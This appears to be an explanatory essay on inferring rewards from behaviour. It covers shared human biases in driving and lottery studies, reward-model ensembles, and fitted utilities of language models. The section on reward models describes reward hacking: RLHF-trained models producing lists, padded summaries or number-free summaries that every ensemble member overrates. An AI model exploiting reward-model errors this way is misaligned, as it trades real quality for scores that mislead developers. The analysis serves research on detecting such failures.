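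In their test, a simulated driver had to reach a goal on a small grid with parked cars, traffic cones and patches of ice. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, hitting a cone lost 10 and hitting a parked car lost 100. Ice carried no penalty, but a car on it had a 40% chance of sliding sideways. The driver tended not to take the ice into account and so drove over it. Banerjee and colleagues generated 100 drives and fitted ordinary IRL to them. They gave it the true rewards for the goal, cones and cars, and let it fit a bonus for driving on ice, random noise and a different discount rate.

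No combination of these reproduced the driver's behavior. The best fit was much noisier and sometimes missed the goal. The simulated driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one mostly crossed the first and avoided the second. So a shared bias can show up as poor fit, which an analyst could detect before comparing any two people.

It is unclear how often this would happen. Banerjee and colleagues looked for a scenario that would demonstrate the problem, and their reward had only a few adjustable parameters. An estimator with a separate reward for every square and move could have matched the driver's average choices on each square by using the log π reward, but it would have concluded that the driver likes certain patches of ice. The warning therefore depends on the analyst restricting the reward.

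They also suggest that someone who has driven mostly in North Dakota learns to watch for ice, while someone from southern California may not. All of these drivers want to arrive without crashing, but because of where they learned to drive, two Californians would appear to agree that ice is attractive, and a Californian and a North Dakotan would appear to disagree.

In a further simulation, Banerjee and colleagues modelled attention explicitly. They simulated 215 drivers with different attentional biases in ten traffic scenes recorded on real roads, and recovered those biases from about twelve minutes of driving per driver. However, they assumed that the reward was known. A comparison of values would require inferring attention and reward together, which they left to future work, along with tests on human driving.

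### Lotteries without risk

The biases discussed so far belonged to simulated people. Economists disagree about whether real patterns of choice are biases or preferences, most recently in the case of lotteries. People tend to overvalue small chances of winning money and undervalue large ones, and they do the opposite with losses. They also weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains these patterns as attitudes to risk. An analyst who fitted it to a group of people would probably conclude that they share these attitudes.

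*Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) tested how people value lotteries when the risk is removed. Participants saw 100 boxes, for example 90 containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box opened at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, they received the average of all the boxes, in this case $22.50 for certain. The two versions looked almost identical, and the same people valued both. Valuing a mirror at anything other than its average was a mistake that lost money.

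The patterns appeared anyway. Averaged across tasks, the misjudgement of small and large chances was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who deviated more in one version also deviated more in the other, with a correlation of 0.68. Only 14% of people showed the patterns in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concluded that the patterns are largely mistakes people make because lotteries are hard to evaluate. In IRL terms, the mirrors were a negative control, because attitudes to risk could not have affected the answers, and most of the apparent agreement about risk remained.

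In *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment*, Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025) reanalysed the data and attributed the results to a confusing experiment. Simonsohn reports on the blog Data Colada that 75% of participants made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Of all participants, 21% gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 more than a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Among the quarter who made no errors on the comprehension questions, the median participant valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

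They attribute the rest to careless answers, which can produce the pattern that prospect theory predicts. Suppose that people choose a value between $0 and $25, that four in five value every mirror correctly, and that one in five answers at random, with an average of $12.50. The mean value will be $4.50 instead of $2.50 for the 10% mirror, and $20.50 instead of $22.50 for the 90% mirror. The means show the classic pattern even though nobody has misjudged a probability, while the medians are exactly right.

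*Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* (Oprea, 2025) shows that the pattern in the mirrors survives among the error-free participants if one uses means. Oprea argued that the median misses it because many people answer correctly and most of the others err in the same direction. About three quarters of the errors were in the direction prospect theory predicts. Oprea added that the comprehension questions were meant to train participants, who improved as they went along, and that the correlation between lotteries and mirrors also holds among those who made no errors.

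The direction of the errors is weak evidence, though, because random answers would lean the same way. Random answers spread evenly over the list would overvalue the 10% mirror 90% of the time and the 25% mirror 75% of the time. The correlation is stronger evidence. Carelessness could explain part of it, since people who answer carelessly in one half of an experiment probably do so in the other, but there should be fewer careless people among participants who passed every comprehension question.

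A larger study has since supported the critics on the main point. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people, who chose between a safer and a riskier option or between riskless versions of the same two. At first, choices in the two versions looked alike. In the simplest tasks, people chose the safer option 76% of the time and its riskless counterpart 64% of the time. Someone who always picked the option with the higher average would have done so 50% of the time. But when the researchers made the absence of risk more obvious, or counted only the tasks that people had understood, the pattern mostly faded from the riskless version and remained strong in the risky one.

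So Oprea's mirrors probably exaggerated how much of the apparent attitude to risk is error. They also show that a negative control can mislead in the same way as an estimator. If participants mistake the control for the real task, the two will produce the same result for a reason unrelated to the hypothesis.

The same debate extends to procrastination. *Complexity and Time* (Enke, Graeber and Oprea, 2025) reports that hyperbolic discounting of money appears almost unchanged in tasks that require similar calculations but involve no delay. If this finding is right, the more flexible estimator in Alice's example would have the wrong type of bias for these experiments, because it would attribute to impatience what came from difficult arithmetic. But the finding concerns valuations of money, and people may put off tedious work for other reasons. The critics' question about the mirrors also applies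 here, since participants may not have understood that the no-delay tasks involved no waiting.

### How widely people share these patterns

In *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (2022), Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues asked 13,629 people in 61 countries to choose between amounts of money now and later, scaled to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Further questions tested for five anomalies, including present bias. Someone shows present bias if, for example, they take $500 now over $550 in a year but prefer $550 in two years to $500 in one.

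Every anomaly appeared in every country. Differences between countries accounted for at most 20% of the variance in how steeply people discounted, and for 2% to 8% of the variance in each of the main anomalies. People from the same country were therefore not much more alike than people from different countries.

But no anomaly was common to everyone. The most frequent, discounting gains more than losses, appeared in 40% of participants, and 46% showed none of the five. Ruggeri and colleagues call the tendency "globalizable (though not universal)". If 40% of people have a bias, two people chosen at random will both have it only about 16% of the time, so it can't explain much agreement between individuals. It will affect every national average, though, so average rewards could agree closely across countries because of the bias.

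The choices were hypothetical, and some apparent anomalies may be careless answers, which would also occur in every country. However, Ruggeri and colleagues removed nearly half of the original 25,877 responses, many of them for failing an attention check or answering too quickly.

### When a shared tendency may be a value

Perhaps a tendency that appears in 61 countries is part of what people want. If so, correcting for it would remove a real value from the inferred reward, and the agreement the tendency produces would reflect shared values.

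This is plausible for discounting itself. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing down the perceptual explanation of the date/delay effect in temporal discounting*, note that discounting may be rational because the risk of never receiving a reward grows with time, though some of the anomalies are harder to justify. Inflation is another reason to discount. If prices rise 50% a year, $550 in a year buys what $367 buys today, so anyone should take $500 now instead. Ruggeri and colleagues found much steeper discounting where inflation was extreme. An estimator that treated this as present bias would wrongly classify a sensible response to inflation as a flaw.

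Agreement between inferred rewards doesn't help determine whether a component common to all demonstrators is a bias or a value, because the analyst would see the same data in either case. In the five-part model, common human bias had a variance of 0.3, and two drivers' inferred rewards correlated at 0.80. If the drivers valued that component, their inferred rewards would still correlate at 0.80, but the correlation between each inferred reward and what its driver values would rise from 0.45 to 0.71.

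However, an estimator that leaves out a tendency is still wrong even if we call the tendency a value. Suppose Dan halves the weight he gives the future because he has a considered preference for living in the present. Finishing the task is still worth 30 to him, and the estimator that assumes optimal planning still puts it below 1. The analyst has to model the halving whether it is a bias or a value. The distinction matters later, when someone uses the reward to decide whether to help Dan start earlier or leave him alone.

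People can share mistakes as easily as tastes, so we learn little about which one a tendency is from how common it is. Drivers who misjudge their closing speed get too close to the car in front because of a false belief that they would correct if they knew, not because they like being close. Bernheim and colleagues base their account on this idea. They distinguish misunderstanding the options and failing to find the best one from judging badly what matters, and argue that only the first two can be proved to be mistakes. If someone knows all the effects of sugary drinks and still thinks the drinks are worth it, those facts cannot show that the judgement is wrong.

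This suggests checking whether a pattern persists among people who understand their options. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to fill in a table of the chances and prizes for each lottery. Those who did so correctly chose the safer option 75% of the time, compared with 67% for those who made errors, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the risk aversion. But in the riskless tasks, where the researchers knew the right answer, the table check missed about a quarter of the mistakes.

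People's reported confidence in their choices turned out to be a less reliable measure of mistakes. Participants often reported low confidence because a gamble might turn out badly or because the options were almost equally good, and neither is a reason to think the choice was mistaken. *Note on When are Decisions Improvable* disputes how Bernheim and colleagues tested this measure.

Changes that should make no difference can also help distinguish biases from values. The date/delay effect in Bröder and Krauß's title is the tendency to discount a wait differently when it is described by a calendar date than by its length. Hardly anyone would defend caring about that, so a preference that depends on the wording is a good candidate for a bias. A tendency is more likely to be a value if it persists after rewording, better information and time to think.

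An advance choice can test for procrastination. Suppose Fay has the same habit as the others and would get a reward of 1.5 from finishing. When asked the evening before to sign up for the work, Fay gives half weight to both the cost and the reward, values the plan at (−1 + 1.5)/2 = 0.25 and agrees. In the morning the cost gets full weight and the reward still gets half, so the value is −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 and Fay backs out. An optimal planner who had learned nothing overnight would not back out, so the reversal is evidence of a bias in the estimator's sense. Behaviour alone cannot show which of the two choices reflects Fay's values.

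The analyst could then show Fay the pattern and offer a binding commitment. If Fay accepts it, and would pay for it, that is reason to treat the morning's refusal as a mistake. If Fay understands the pattern and would still rather keep the morning free, the refusal looks more like a value. Both readings assume that an informed choice made in advance counts for more than one made on the spot, and an analyst who relies on this assumption should state it alongside the inferred reward.

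## Reward models with shared data and starting weights

Developers of language models also infer rewards from human choices. They show people a prompt with two answers, record which answer each person prefers, and train a neural network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The people who compare the answers are the demonstrators, and the rationality model is usually the Boltzmann comparison formula with β = 1, which this literature calls the Bradley–Terry model. Because the formula uses only the difference between two scores, adding a constant to every score for one prompt does not change any prediction.

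A reward model learns in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict missing pieces of a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained weights (the network's adjustable numbers) further on the human comparisons. A random seed controls the randomness in each stage.

Developers then use the scores to get better answers from a language model. One method, best-of-n, generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Another, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Because both methods select for high scores, they favour answers that the reward model overrates as well as good answers, a problem known as reward hacking. The usual remedy is an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, often by averaging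 them. If the models make different mistakes, an answer that one overrates will get poor scores from the others.

### Same starting weights, different starting weights

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early controlled test of how much reward models' mistakes differ. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in the pretraining seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of web text each copy read. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. All 25 learned from the same comparisons, but only those fine-tuned from the same copy started with the same pretrained weights.

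On new comparisons similar to those in training, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest models predicted people's choices between summaries 71.4% of the time, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Eisenstein and colleagues then gave the models 16 candidate answers to each prompt and counted how often two models chose the same answer as best. Two models choosing at random would match about 6% of the time.

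| Size of reward model | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different seeds | Helpful answers, same pretraining seed | Helpful answers, different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 70% | 45% | 62% | 41% |
| 770 million weights | 65% | 39% | 58% | 41% |
| 3 billion weights | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |

Some of this agreement reflects real differences in summary quality. But a pretraining seed contains no information about what the raters value, so the extra 11 to 26 points in the same-seed columns come from the estimator.

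When one of the largest reward models picked the best of 64 summaries, it gave its picks an average score of 2.88, compared with 0.67 for a random summary. Models with the same pretraining seed gave those picks an average of 2.63, and models with other seeds gave them 2.35. The improvement over a random summary was therefore 89% as large when scored by same-seed models and 76% as large when scored by the others. A developer who checked a reward model only against others built on the same weights would be too confident in it.

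Ensembles that varied the pretraining seed also worked better than those that varied only the fine-tuning seed. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model to judge the best of 64 summaries against the language model's ordinary output. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90.0% with one that varied the pretraining seed. Because the judge was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, it might have shared their errors, so the researchers repeated the test with PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those comparisons. The ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2 detected more reward hacking after RLHF.

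### Errors that every member shared

Reward models with different pretraining seeds still shared some errors. After RLHF with an ensemble trained on helpfulness, about half of the language model's answers were lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human comparisons. In the summarization task, summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both. In a third task, which rewarded summaries for being factually consistent with a news article, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since this reduced the number of claims that could be wrong.

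The ensemble did not prevent any of this, because every member gave these answers high scores. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that RLHF moves the answers far from the ones people compared, into a region where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Their conclusion is more negative than that of Coste and colleagues (2023), who found that ensembles were an effective remedy, but who used synthetic labels instead of human judgements.

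Later work has found similar limits. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites studies of correlated failures across large families of language models. It also cites *Nine judges, two effective votes* (Kohli, 2026), which measured how many independent votes a panel of AI judges is worth.

### Why averaging leaves the common error

Afrin and Shihab's own contribution is an analysis of which errors survive averaging. Suppose an ensemble has J members, each member's error has variance σ², and the errors of two members correlate at ρ on average. The error of the ensemble's average score then has variance

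Var(average error) = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

With σ² = 1 and independent errors, four members reduce the variance to 0.25. With ρ = 0.6, four members reduce it only to 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70, ten reduce it to 0.64, and no number of members brings it below 0.60. The four correlated members reduce the variance only as much as 1 / 0.70, or about 1.4, independent ones would.

Developers often treat disagreement between members as a warning that a score is unreliable. Split each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u that is the member's own. With J members,

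Var(average error) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

where disagreement is the variance of the members' scores around their average. The shared part appears in the first formula but not in the second. Here are two ensembles of four whose members are equally inaccurate on their own:

| | Near copies | Independent members |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared error | 0.9 | 0 |
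| Variance of each member's own error | 0.1 | 1 |
| Variance of the average's error | 0.925 | 0.25 |
| Expected disagreement | 0.075 | 0.75 |

The near copies disagree a tenth as much as the other ensemble, but their average has nearly four times the error variance. A developer who picked the ensemble with less disagreement would get the worse one. Low disagreement shows that the ensemble is internally consistent, which is reliability in Campbell and Fiske's sense.

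Afrin and Shihab also prove that no calculation on the members' scores can reveal the shared error. Suppose all four members score a list 2 points above a paragraph with the same content. The scores would be the same whether the list is 2 points better or every member overrates lists by 2 points. Detecting the error requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an additional assumption.

The shared error does more damage when a developer picks the best-scoring answer from a larger set. If the errors in the averaged scores are normally distributed with variance v, the ensemble overstates the best of K answers by at most √(2v log K) in expectation, excluding any constant it adds to all answers to a prompt. For the best of 16, the limit is 2.26 points for the near copies and 1.18 for the independent members.

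In Afrin and Shihab's experiments with real reward models, a panel of four was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges. That figure may be too low, because they measured each judge's error as its distance from the score of another reward model. As they point out, any error in this reference model looks like an error that all the judges share. If four judges had fully independent errors and the reference model was as noisy as each of them, their measured errors would correlate at 0.5 and the panel would appear equivalent to 1.6 independent judges.

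Another of their tests avoids this problem by using school mathematics problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 attempts at each problem, and the judges chose one. At least one attempt was correct for 37% of the test problems. A panel of five judges chose a correct attempt for 10% of the problems, about 3 points more than single judges managed on average. More elaborate ways of weighting the judges did not clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the language model's attempts were correct, so these numbers may not carry over to better models.

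### Same data, different scores

Sharing training data does not guarantee agreement either. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on the same set of about 50,000 comparisons, with the same settings, and used them to score the preferred answers in four benchmark sets. For a typical answer, the variance of the ten scores was above 3, and the average variance was above 4 in every set. A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raising one of two equally scored answers by 2 points gives it an 88% chance of being preferred.

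The ten models also disagreed substantially about the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. The researchers measured this gap to rule out the possibility that the models differed only by a constant for each prompt, which would be harmless.

The ten models shared more than their data. To save computing, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan partly trained one full model, froze its main network, and trained ten output layers on top of it, with 2,048 weights each, so all ten used the same internal description of every answer. The output layers trained for only half a pass through the data with a small step size, so part of their disagreement may come from their random starting weights and might have shrunk with longer training.

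This result fits with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that 25 models with nearly equal accuracy often chose different answers. The comparisons determine which of two familiar answers should score higher, but they leave the scores of unfamiliar answers largely open. The models disagree where chance determines those scores, but they agree, rightly or wrongly, where the scores depend on the network design, text and comparisons they share.

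Disagreement can still warn of the first kind of gap. When Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan penalised a small language model for moving towards answers on which the ten scores varied widely, the chance that RLHF made the model worse fell from 29% to 5%. They used a larger reward model to judge quality, so the test could not detect errors that the larger model shared with the ten.

### Utilities that grow alike

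Language models can also be the demonstrators. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and asked which they would prefer. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and fitted a utility, which plays the part of a reward, to each of 500 outcomes. They used a Thurstonian model, a relative of Bradley–Terry in which the utility of outcome x varies from one choice to the next around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x):

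P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap into a probability.

More capable models, as measured by a standard knowledge test, had more similar fitted utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suggest that overlapping pretraining data is the main cause. They compare it to earlier findings that the internal representations of large models, the patterns of activity that encode words and images, become more alike as the models grow.

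Later work partly supports both ideas. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traced language models' tendency to produce similar text to patterns already present after pretraining, and found that instruction tuning amplifies them. That study concerns the variety in models' writing, including their metaphors, so it is only indirect evidence about utilities. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' representations match well in their overall layout but less well among close neighbours. Utilities could follow the same pattern, with models agreeing that an asteroid strike is worse than a government shutdown but differing on outcomes of similar value. A single similarity score over 500 outcomes would mostly reflect the large gaps in value between outcomes.

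Another, simpler explanation is that small models answer more randomly. Suppose that values common to all models contribute a variance of 0.3 to each model's fitted utilities, and values particular to that model contribute 0.2. If noise adds 0.5 for small models, two of them will correlate at 0.3 / 1.0 = 0.30. If noise adds only 0.05 for large models, two of them will correlate at 0.3 / 0.55 = 0.55, although their values are no more alike than the small models' values. This is plausible because Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more decisive and contradicted themselves less often. Analysts could check by fitting each model's utilities twice, on separate halves of its answers, using the differences between the two fits to estimate the noise, and correcting the similarity between models for it.

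Understanding the options would have a similar effect. The outcomes include receiving $10 and receiving $500,000, and any model that interprets the question correctly will rank those two the same way.

### What a forced choice adds

The two-option format may also create preferences. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested GPT-4o, one of the models that Mazeika and colleagues had found to value lives in some countries above lives in others. When the answer scale had no neutral point, GPT-4o's answers produced a ranking of countries similar to the earlier one. When the researchers added a neutral point, the model consistently valued lives equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gave 24 models the options "equal preference" and "depends". When asked directly about their preferences, the models chose one of these in 48% to 100% of cases.

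If most models are neutral on most questions, a forced choice records whatever breaks the tie. Models with similar training could well break ties in similar ways, and their fitted utilities would then agree on preferences that none of the models expresses when allowed to be neutral. Mazeika and colleagues found that GPT-4o's utilities stayed stable across seven languages, different phrasings and option labels, typos, and long passages of unrelated code. But every version required a choice between two options, so these checks rule out wording as the cause, but not the forced-choice format.

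A neutral option can also hide a preference, because developers train language models to be diplomatic and "all lives are equal" is the diplomatic answer. One way to choose between forced choices and questions with a neutral option is to test which better predicts what models do elsewhere. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models in the Mazeika study named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. However, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), which repeated the fitting procedure with forced choices, reports a gap between models' utilities and their behaviour. Forced choices therefore give some information about how models act, but not a reliable account of it.

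### One ranking or several

The fitted model also assumes that each language model has a single ranking of outcomes plus noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven open-weight models in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. In one task, where a runaway car must hit one of two people, GPT-OSS 20B made a cycle of choices that no single ranking can produce. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

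One consistency rule requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. Across nearly all models and tasks, violations of this rule were too large to be noise around one ranking. The test is slightly unfair to Mazeika and colleagues' model, because it assumes that every option is equally noisy. Their model gives each outcome its own variance, so it can break the rule, although it cannot produce a full cycle like the one above.

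Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of up to five rankings, chosen at random. It predicted unseen choices at least as well as a single ranking in most cases, with the largest gains on the car dilemmas and a physics task.

This matters for comparisons because a single fitted ranking can make different models look the same. Suppose one model is indifferent between saving a doctor and saving a child, while another firmly favours the doctor in half its answers and the child in the other half. Both models choose each option 50% of the time, so the fit gives the two options equal utility in each model. Chawla and colleagues found real pairs of models with similar overall rankings but some underlying rankings that disagreed. They also found the reverse in Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 31B, whose overall rankings on the car dilemmas were almost unrelated (a correlation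 of 0.06). Both models come from the same developer, so a common origin does not ensure agreement here either.

The extra rankings may reflect confusion rather than extra sets of values. Chawla and colleagues ran the same procedure on questions with correct answers, such as which of two American cities has more people, and several models again needed more than one ranking. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest city, third in some of its rankings and 41st in its main one. They interpret multiple rankings as confusion on factual questions and as several value systems on moral ones. But the choices look the same in both cases, so models may be confused about the car dilemmas too.

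## Tests that change the estimator or the demonstrators

A perturbation test changes one part of an analysis and checks whether the inferred rewards still agree. If two drivers' inferred rewards match because of the estimator, a sufficiently different estimator should infer different rewards for them. If they match because the drivers want the same things, replacing one driver with someone who wants something else should end the match.

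### Refitting the same recordings

Before looking at any results, the analyst lists the alternatives that are as acceptable as the default estimator. For the motorway recordings, these might be three feature sets (speed and gap; those plus smoothness; and all three plus lane position), three priors of different widths, and three discount rates (0.90, 0.95 and 0.99). They might also include three rationality models: Boltzmann choice with a long planning horizon, Boltzmann choice with a five-second horizon, and a model that allows for present bias. The analyst then fits each driver's recording with all 81 combinations.

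In the five-part model, two drivers' rewards from the same estimator correlate at 0.80. Suppose a second estimator has an artefact of the same size, unrelated to the first one's. If each driver's reward comes from a different estimator, the two rewards share only the drivers' common values (0.1) and common human bias (0.3), so they correlate at 0.40. The drop of 0.40 is the size of the artefact. Two rewards for the same driver, one from each estimator, also share personal values and the noise in that recording, so they correlate at 0.60. If the second estimator uses a recording from another day, the noise is no longer shared and the correlation is 0.50.

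Most of the remaining agreement of 0.40 comes from bias. Without any shared values, the agreement would still be 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.33, because both estimators make the same error in interpreting the drivers' late braking. Only a rationality model that allows for this bias would lower the agreement, so the grid needs such a model for each bias the analyst finds plausible.

Changing one part at a time takes nine fits per driver (the default, plus two alternatives for each of four parts). The results are easy to interpret, but this method can miss agreement that either of two assumptions would produce on its own. In the earlier example, the two drivers' recordings imply speed weights of +3 and −3, with a standard error of 1, if β is 1, and +12 and −12, with a standard error of 4, if β is 0.25. The prior has a mean of 2, and the analyst is unsure about both its width and β. The table gives the two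 inferred weights in each case.

| Standard deviation of the prior | β = 0.25 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.15 and 1.78 | 2.20 and 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 3.23 and 0.27 | 2.69 and −1.46 |

If an analyst starts with the assumptions in the top left cell and changes only one, both drivers will still seem to like speed. Changing both reveals that one driver dislikes it. The group selection models that Wade surveyed had a similar problem.

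A full grid can take too long to run. In their study of pedestrians and drivers in simulated traffic, Kim and colleagues needed up to 75 hours to fit their own model to one pedestrian, so fitting 81 versions for all 52 pedestrians could take about 316,000 hours. Statistical designs can select nine of the 81 combinations so that every pair of options from different parts, such as a narrow prior with a discount rate of 0.99, occurs exactly once. This takes no more fits than changing one part at a time and includes joint changes, but nine fits are too few to tell which pair of changes mattered.

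### Changes that test nothing

Some robustness checks in a grid cannot fail, such as trying a new normalisation or, with plenty of data, a new β. Any agreement remains after these changes whether or not the demonstrators share values, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result should not change the analyst's odds.

Some changes have no effect, and these are not always obvious. For example, a new discount rate does nothing if each recorded decision stands alone, because there is no later reward to discount.

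Kim and colleagues tested a change of this kind to separate its effect from that of their planning model. The standard method in their study fits a potential-shaping term along with the reward. Removing the term did not significantly change the accuracy of the method's predictions on either task. On the highway task, the rewards with and without the term correlated at 0.89, compared with 0.83 for two runs of the standard method. On the pedestrian task, the figures were 0.81 and 0.85. Removing the term changed the reward about as much as rerunning the standard method did, so the result deserves about as much weight as a rerun.

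Inert changes are still useful because they show the most agreement the analyst can expect after a real change. A low correlation after an inert change also points to a fault in the fitting.

### Two features and two estimators

In the paper that distinguished reliability from validity, Campbell and Fiske also proposed a way to lay out such comparisons, the multitrait-multimethod matrix. The researcher measures at least two traits by at least two methods and tabulates all the correlations across people. For inferred rewards, the traits could be the weights on speed and smoothness, and the methods could be two estimators as unlike as the analyst can make them. Here is such a matrix with invented numbers for a large group of drivers:

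| | Speed, estimator 1 | Smoothness, estimator 1 | Speed, estimator 2 | Smoothness, estimator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, estimator 1 | 0.8 | | | |
| Smoothness, estimator 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | | |
| Speed, estimator 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Smoothness, estimator 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The 0.8s on the diagonal are retest correlations between Monday's and Friday's recordings. Campbell and Fiske would look first at the correlations for the same feature across estimators, which are 0.2. These should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing, but with fewer than about a hundred drivers, 0.2 would not be distinguishable from zero. They should also exceed the correlations between different features across estimators, which are 0.1, and they do so narrowly.

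The next criterion is that weights for the same feature should correlate more strongly across estimators than weights for different features do within one estimator. The matrix fails this criterion because the two correlations are 0.2 and 0.5. A driver's speed weight from estimator 1 therefore predicts the smoothness weight from estimator 1 better than it predicts the speed weight from estimator 2. The last criterion, that the features should correlate with each other in the same pattern throughout the matrix, can be tested only with at least three features.

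Only 0.1 of the 0.5 correlation between liking speed and liking a smooth ride remains when the two weights come from different estimators. The rest is distortion, which could arise, for example, if the first estimator overstates both weights for drivers who plan only a few seconds ahead. An analyst who had only that estimator would see weights with a repeatability of 0.8 and a stable correlation between them, and might report the correlation as a finding about drivers.

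Campbell and Fiske found that strong method effects were typical of real data. In a 1937 experiment, hunger and thirst in laboratory animals correlated at 0.87 when both were measured with an activity wheel, about as high as the wheel's retest correlations of 0.83 and 0.92. Hunger measured with the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured with an obstruction box, so the wheel scores seem to have mostly reflected something specific to wheel running.

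Two estimators usually have more in common than the ones in the matrix. If those two shared a discount rate that added 0.3 to every correlation between them, the 0.2 would become 0.5 and the 0.1 would become 0.4. Campbell and Fiske point out that relative validity can still be judged from the difference between these correlations, which stays at 0.1. But if both estimators made an error that affected only the speed weight, only the speed correlation would rise, and the analyst would mistake the increase for validity.

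*Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) updates the method with data from 18,047 students on five constructs, such as interest and self-concept, in five school subjects. It first estimates each construct from several questions, which makes it possible to correct the correlations for measurement error. For inferred rewards, several recordings of each driver could take the place of the questions. With a retest correlation of 0.8 throughout, the correction divides every other entry in the matrix by 0.8, so the 0.2 becomes 0.25 and the 0.5 becomes 0.63. The conclusion stays the same here, though it could change if one estimator were much noisier than the other. The correction removes only noise, so a distortion that recurs in every recording still counts as real variation.

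Marsh and colleagues also use significance tests instead of judging the correlations by eye. One tests whether the average correlation for the same trait exceeds the average for different traits. Showing a significant difference between 0.2 and 0.1 in the driving matrix would take roughly a hundred drivers, about twice as many people as did each task in Kim and colleagues' foresight study.

Their last change is to treat traits and methods symmetrically, because a method effect may be worth studying in its own right. If the distortion in the driving matrix comes from how far ahead people plan, then three fifths of the variance in estimator 1's speed weight reflects differences in foresight. A psychologist studying foresight might find that part of the variance useful, provided it was labeled as foresight.

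### Two ways of modelling foresight

Kim and colleagues did part of such a comparison on real people by inferring each person's reward under two planning assumptions. The two rewards correlated at about 0.75 for the 52 pedestrians and 0.86 for the 47 drivers, close to the correlations between reruns of a single method. The pedestrian shortfall was small but consistent, with the correlation between methods below the new method's rerun correlation for 46 pedestrians and below the standard method's for all 52.

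Dividing each correlation by the geometric mean of the two methods' rerun correlations roughly corrects for noise. The corrected correlations are 0.91 for the pedestrians and about 1 for the drivers, so changing the planning model hardly changed the inferred reward.

How much this proves depends on how different the planning models were. The new method trains several planners for each person. On the pedestrian task, they add up rewards explicitly over at most 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and each planner has a critic, a learned estimate of the value of everything after that. An appendix to the study shows that if the critics were perfect, the signal each planner learns from would be the same on average for any number of steps. The number of steps therefore matters only because the critics are imperfect.

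In practice it did matter. In dangerous situations near vehicles, planners with 2 or 3 steps waited 35% to 42% of the time, while those with 5 or 10 steps waited 22% to 25%. The new method also predicted more of the actions in unseen episodes, 64.7% against 54.9% for pedestrians and 71.8% against 62.9% for drivers. But neither method describes a pedestrian who ignores everything more than ten steps away, and assuming that kind of short-sightedness might have changed the reward more.

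Besides the inputs and training scheme mentioned earlier, both methods used a discount rate of 0.99, Boltzmann choice and the same small reward network, with a hidden layer of eight units. In training, both added a fixed reward at the end of every episode. On the pedestrian task this was up to 100 points for getting across, depending on the time left, −10 to −100 for a collision, depending on its severity, and −10 for running out of time. Both methods therefore assumed from the start that all participants want equally to arrive unhurt, and the inferred reward only had to explain the rest of their behavior. If that assumption is wrong for some participants, both methods will be wrong about them.

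Part of the correlation may also come from how often people choose each action. Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards for all five possible actions in every situation, and the drivers kept their speed and lane 78% of the time. Two methods could agree quite well after learning little more than that keeping speed and lane is usually right. Subtracting each action's average reward before correlating would remove this effect.

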